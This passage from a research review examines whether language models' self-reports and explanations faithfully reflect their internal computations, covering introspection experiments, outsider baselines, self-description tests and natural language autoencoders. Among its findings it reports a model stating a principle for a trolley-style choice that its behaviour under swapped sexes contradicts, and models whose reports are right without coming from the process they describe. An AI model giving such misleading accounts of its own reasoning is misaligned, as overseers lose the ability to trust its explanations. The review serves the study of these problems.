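If Macbeth's target weight for noise is −80 but the model's learned weight is 0, a report of 0 is faithful and a report of −80 is unfaithful, even though −80 matches the labelling rule. A test of faithfulness should therefore compare the report with the weights recovered from the model's choices, not with the target weights.

In Plunkett and colleagues' data, these comparisons are hard to separate because the learned and target weights are so similar. A model that reported every target weight exactly, even with no information about where its choices departed from them, would score 0.84 or 0.87 in the table, higher than either model scored even after practice. The practice also used the target weights as the correct answers. A more revealing analysis would check whether the reports are closer to the learned or the target weights on the attributes where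 the two differ most.

Plunkett and colleagues also tested 100 new characters whose preferences they hadn't trained. Practice at reporting raised the correlation between reported and learned weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These characters had no target weights that the models could report instead, but the models could again rely on common sense. A model that chooses cereal for Jean Valjean using ordinary ideas about cereal can use those same ideas to produce an accurate report.

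### Newer models and a test for a shared cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma-4. They saved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at different points in its training on choices. In an early version, the learned weights already correlated at 0.82 with the targets, but the reports correlated at only 0.25 with the learned weights. In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model could follow the rule well before it could state it, and its reports became more accurate without any training on reporting.

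Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but those with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of what their choices showed. Atkinson and colleagues can't yet explain this. Among the Gemma-4 models, only the largest gave accurate reports, and only in some training runs. The delay between choosing and reporting didn't recur in these models.

An accurate report could still come from a different source than the choices, so the researchers looked inside the network. They trained small add-on modules, each for one new character, on top of the early and late versions of Qwen3. For every module, they estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two lists. The similarity averaged 0.34 for 32 modules with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one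 task and tested the other task. Modules with inaccurate reports needed 8 to 12 times as many parts to recover the same share of their effect.

This is better evidence of a shared cause than any match between numbers, but it compares only two underlying networks. Every accurate module used the late version and every inaccurate one used the early version, so some other difference between the versions could have produced the gap. Within the early version, characters with more accurate reports had only slightly higher similarity (a correlation of 0.20). Atkinson and colleagues say that their method can tell groups of models apart, but not individual models. They suggest that an accurate module with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but don't come from the process they describe.

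### Could another model have given the same answer?

If a model's report draws on knowledge of itself, it should be more accurate than an outsider's guess from the same evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which a model seemed able to report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its text is, but failed this test. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence inferred the temperature just as accurately.

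*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations help predict its classifications slightly more than another model's explanations do. Predictor models guessed how a model would classify a case slightly different from one it had already classified, such as a heart patient of another age. The model's own explanation eliminated 30% to 36% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model family. An explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same original answer eliminated 28% to 33%. The advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across families, so the unrelated model's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

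Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. The stated principle sounds reasonable, and only the second choice shows that the model didn't follow it.

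Models did no better when their descriptions had to guide another model's choices. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, had ten models describe themselves, gave each description to other models as instructions, and compared those models' answers to 110 two-option questions with the described model's. On average, the descriptions brought the other models no closer to the described model's answers. Descriptions based on the described model's recorded choices on other questions didn't help either, whether that model or an outside model wrote them. The other models could imitate the described model when given a list of its answers to the test questions. Babu and colleagues add that an accurate description may still fail this test because it is too general to settle the questions.

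Self-descriptions did transfer preferences that the researchers had assigned in a written policy, almost as well as the policy itself. But the model writing the self-description had the policy in its prompt and could paraphrase it, much as GPT-4 could infer the rule from Sherburn and colleagues' examples.

An outsider's background knowledge can also make an explanation look more faithful than it is. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) warn that on familiar tabular datasets, a language model can predict a classifier's output from what it knows about the task. They instead break an explanation into claims, edit the input, and run the classifier to see whether each claim holds. In a survival game where general knowledge helped little, predictions based on the resulting explanations had an accuracy of 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative method. The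 method rejects a claim if removing the named feature changes nothing, so it could reject a true claim about one of two interchangeable features, as in the OR example.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) similarly tested models' claims about which edits would change their decisions. Larger models were right more often. When prompts guided the models with rationales, the edits were closer to human reasons but less likely to change the decision.

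### Internal states put into words

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in 2026, produce an explanation from a model's internal state without asking the model a question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an internal state $h$ into a few English phrases. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the phrases back into a state $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

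$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2.$$

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this rewards phrases for identifying the state, whether or not they correctly describe what it does. If such an autoencoder were built for the timestamp model using scans in which the timestamp and lesion always appeared together, the verbaliser could write "shows a lesion" for the state that encodes a timestamp. The reconstructor could still recover the state perfectly from this false description, because the phrase would pick out exactly the scans with a timestamp.

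The verbaliser's phrases being readable isn't evidence that they are accurate, because it is first trained on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each state, and a penalty then keeps it close to that style. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the internal states, but this figure measures how closely the reconstructed numbers match the originals, not whether the verbaliser's claims are true.

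Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervention. While a model was writing a couplet, the verbaliser's phrases indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a state from each version, and used the difference between the two to alter the model's state. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. In another task, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description "even numbers are rewarded" changed the model's output.

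Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect the output, but they think the edit may work like a new instruction, in which case it wouldn't show that the original state was a belief or a plan. The rhyme example has separate support, because earlier research using other methods had found that Claude plans rhymes. A description without such support needs a test that doesn't depend on the description's wording. With the timestamp model, researchers could erase the timestamp from a scan and leave the lesion in place. If the phrase "shows a lesion" then disappeared, it had been describing the timestamp.
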